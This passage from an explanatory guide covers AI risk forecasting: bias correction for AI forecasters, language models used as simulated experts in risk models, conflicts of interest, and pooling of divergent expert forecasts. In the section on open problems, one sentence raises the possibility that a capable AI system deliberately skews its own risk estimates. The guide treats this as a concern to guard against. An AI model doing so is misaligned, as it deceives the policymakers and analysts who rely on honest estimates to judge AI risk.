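AI models can answer far more seed questions than any person, which makes it possible to estimate their biases properly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, describes a system of the same name that applies a statistical correction for its models' biases. An analyst can estimate such a correction from hundreds of resolved questions, but human panels on AI have produced only a handful.

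Risk forecasts often answer conditional questions, such as "if AI can do this, how likely is that harm?" Alexander says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens. Until there are better results, AI systems' forecasts deserve less weight on conditional questions about risk than on questions about benchmark scores.

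### Simulated experts in risk models

Researchers also use language models to simulate human experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a danger such as ransomware into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. Few people know enough about both AI and cybercrime to estimate these factors, so the researchers use language models as additional estimators, after checking them against humans.

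Checks of simulated experts against human ones have gone fairly well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated experts came within 6% of human probability estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. But the simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the humans did, so their agreement may understate the uncertainty. Their answers also implied that the total risk sometimes fell as AI became able to do harder tasks, which makes little sense. Small errors can also compound in these models. If ten factors are each 6% too high, their product is 79% too high.

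Simulated panels and human experts can agree and both be wrong, so *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. Five simulated experts saw the scores of various AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the score of another agent. For the two leading models tested, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks and were off by about five percentage points on average. Most of this accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark.

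This is impressive, but filling a gap between known scores is much easier than forecasting. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the missing score belonged to the best agent and the panel had to extrapolate beyond the scores it had seen, as forecasting AI progress usually requires. The simulated experts' ranges also contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these as calibrated ranges, so an analyst who wants to use the simulated experts in Cooke's model would have to elicit proper quantiles from them and score those.

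*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, recommends putting experts simulated by language models through a structured process like the Delphi method, with human oversight, and testing how much the answers depend on the choice of model. It also warns of circularity, since language models would be helping to judge the dangers of language models. A capable enough system might even deliberately skew its estimates. Policymakers may also trust human experts more, regardless of the test results.

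More broadly, they recommend building several risk models on different assumptions instead of perfecting a single one. They suggest Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted, much as the worked example weights the two XPT groups. This works well in weather forecasting, where forecasts can be checked every day. With AI catastrophes there are no results to learn from, so the weights would mostly reflect the analyst's starting assumptions. Their other suggestion, comparing the models to find which assumptions cause the differences, is more useful here.

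For now, simulated experts seem most useful for rehearsing a survey. In an afternoon, an analyst can ask them the same question in 20 wordings and see which change the answer. The analyst can also spot a badly worded question by reading the simulated experts' written reasons. When Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panel disagreed with human experts about ransomware, they read its reasons and saw that the question was ambiguous. Clearer wording brought the simulated panel's estimates into line with the human experts'. But an analyst who keeps rewording a question until the two panels match can no longer count the match as evidence.

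### Conflicts of interest and shared views

Many of the people who know most about AI have a stake in the forecasts. Employees of AI companies may own shares worth far more than any prize for accuracy. It would be a mistake to adjust their forecasts for an assumed bias, because its direction is hard to guess. A prediction of rapid progress may attract investors, while a warning of danger may attract regulation or make a product sound powerful.

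Scoring doesn't solve this problem either. An expert can answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant her answer to a target question that nobody will ever be able to check. Hanea and Nane describe consent forms on which experts disclose their conflicts. The analyst should publish these disclosures and calculate the panel's answer with and without the experts who reported conflicts. Experts should not forecast their own employer's decisions, such as the risk rating of its next model. There is less reason to exclude insiders from questions about capabilities, because their knowledge is valuable there and will show up in their scores.

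The same caution applies to those who evaluate the forecasts. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluators, and say that an organization shouldn't provide services to a company and later audit it. They list assigning evaluators at random as one option to study. They also have interests of their own, since several of them helped develop the two risk-modeling methods their paper compares, including the one that uses simulated experts. A comparison by outsiders would be more convincing, though that is no reason to dismiss the paper.

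People from one school of thought can mislead a panel even if they have no financial interest, because they have read the same arguments and trust the same colleagues. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven like-minded people count as fewer than two, and inviting more of them hardly helps. It's better to divide the weight among the schools first and then among each school's members, and to recruit from schools that the panel lacks.

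### When to report disagreement

A pooled forecast can hide a large disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, the concerned group ended at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 10%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. Neither figure is close to what either group believes, and the two differ only because of the averaging formula.

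An analyst can check whether the reasonable ways of pooling forecasts lead to the same decision. A regulator who would act at a 0.5% risk of extinction would act on every pooled figure from the XPT in the table above, though not on the superforecasters' estimate alone. If the regulator's threshold were 2%, the decision would depend on the analyst's choice of weights and pooling rule. In that case the regulator should see both groups' estimates, how many people gave each, and their main reasons for disagreeing.

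The best way to combine forecasts also depends on their purpose. Jackson and colleagues point out that a regulator setting a safety limit may need a cautious upper estimate, while someone choosing between protective measures may need only a ranking. Two risk models could differ tenfold on the expected damage and still rank screening synthetic DNA orders above issuing a public warning. For next year's benchmark scores, a single pooled distribution is usually enough, because the forecasters will soon learn who was right.
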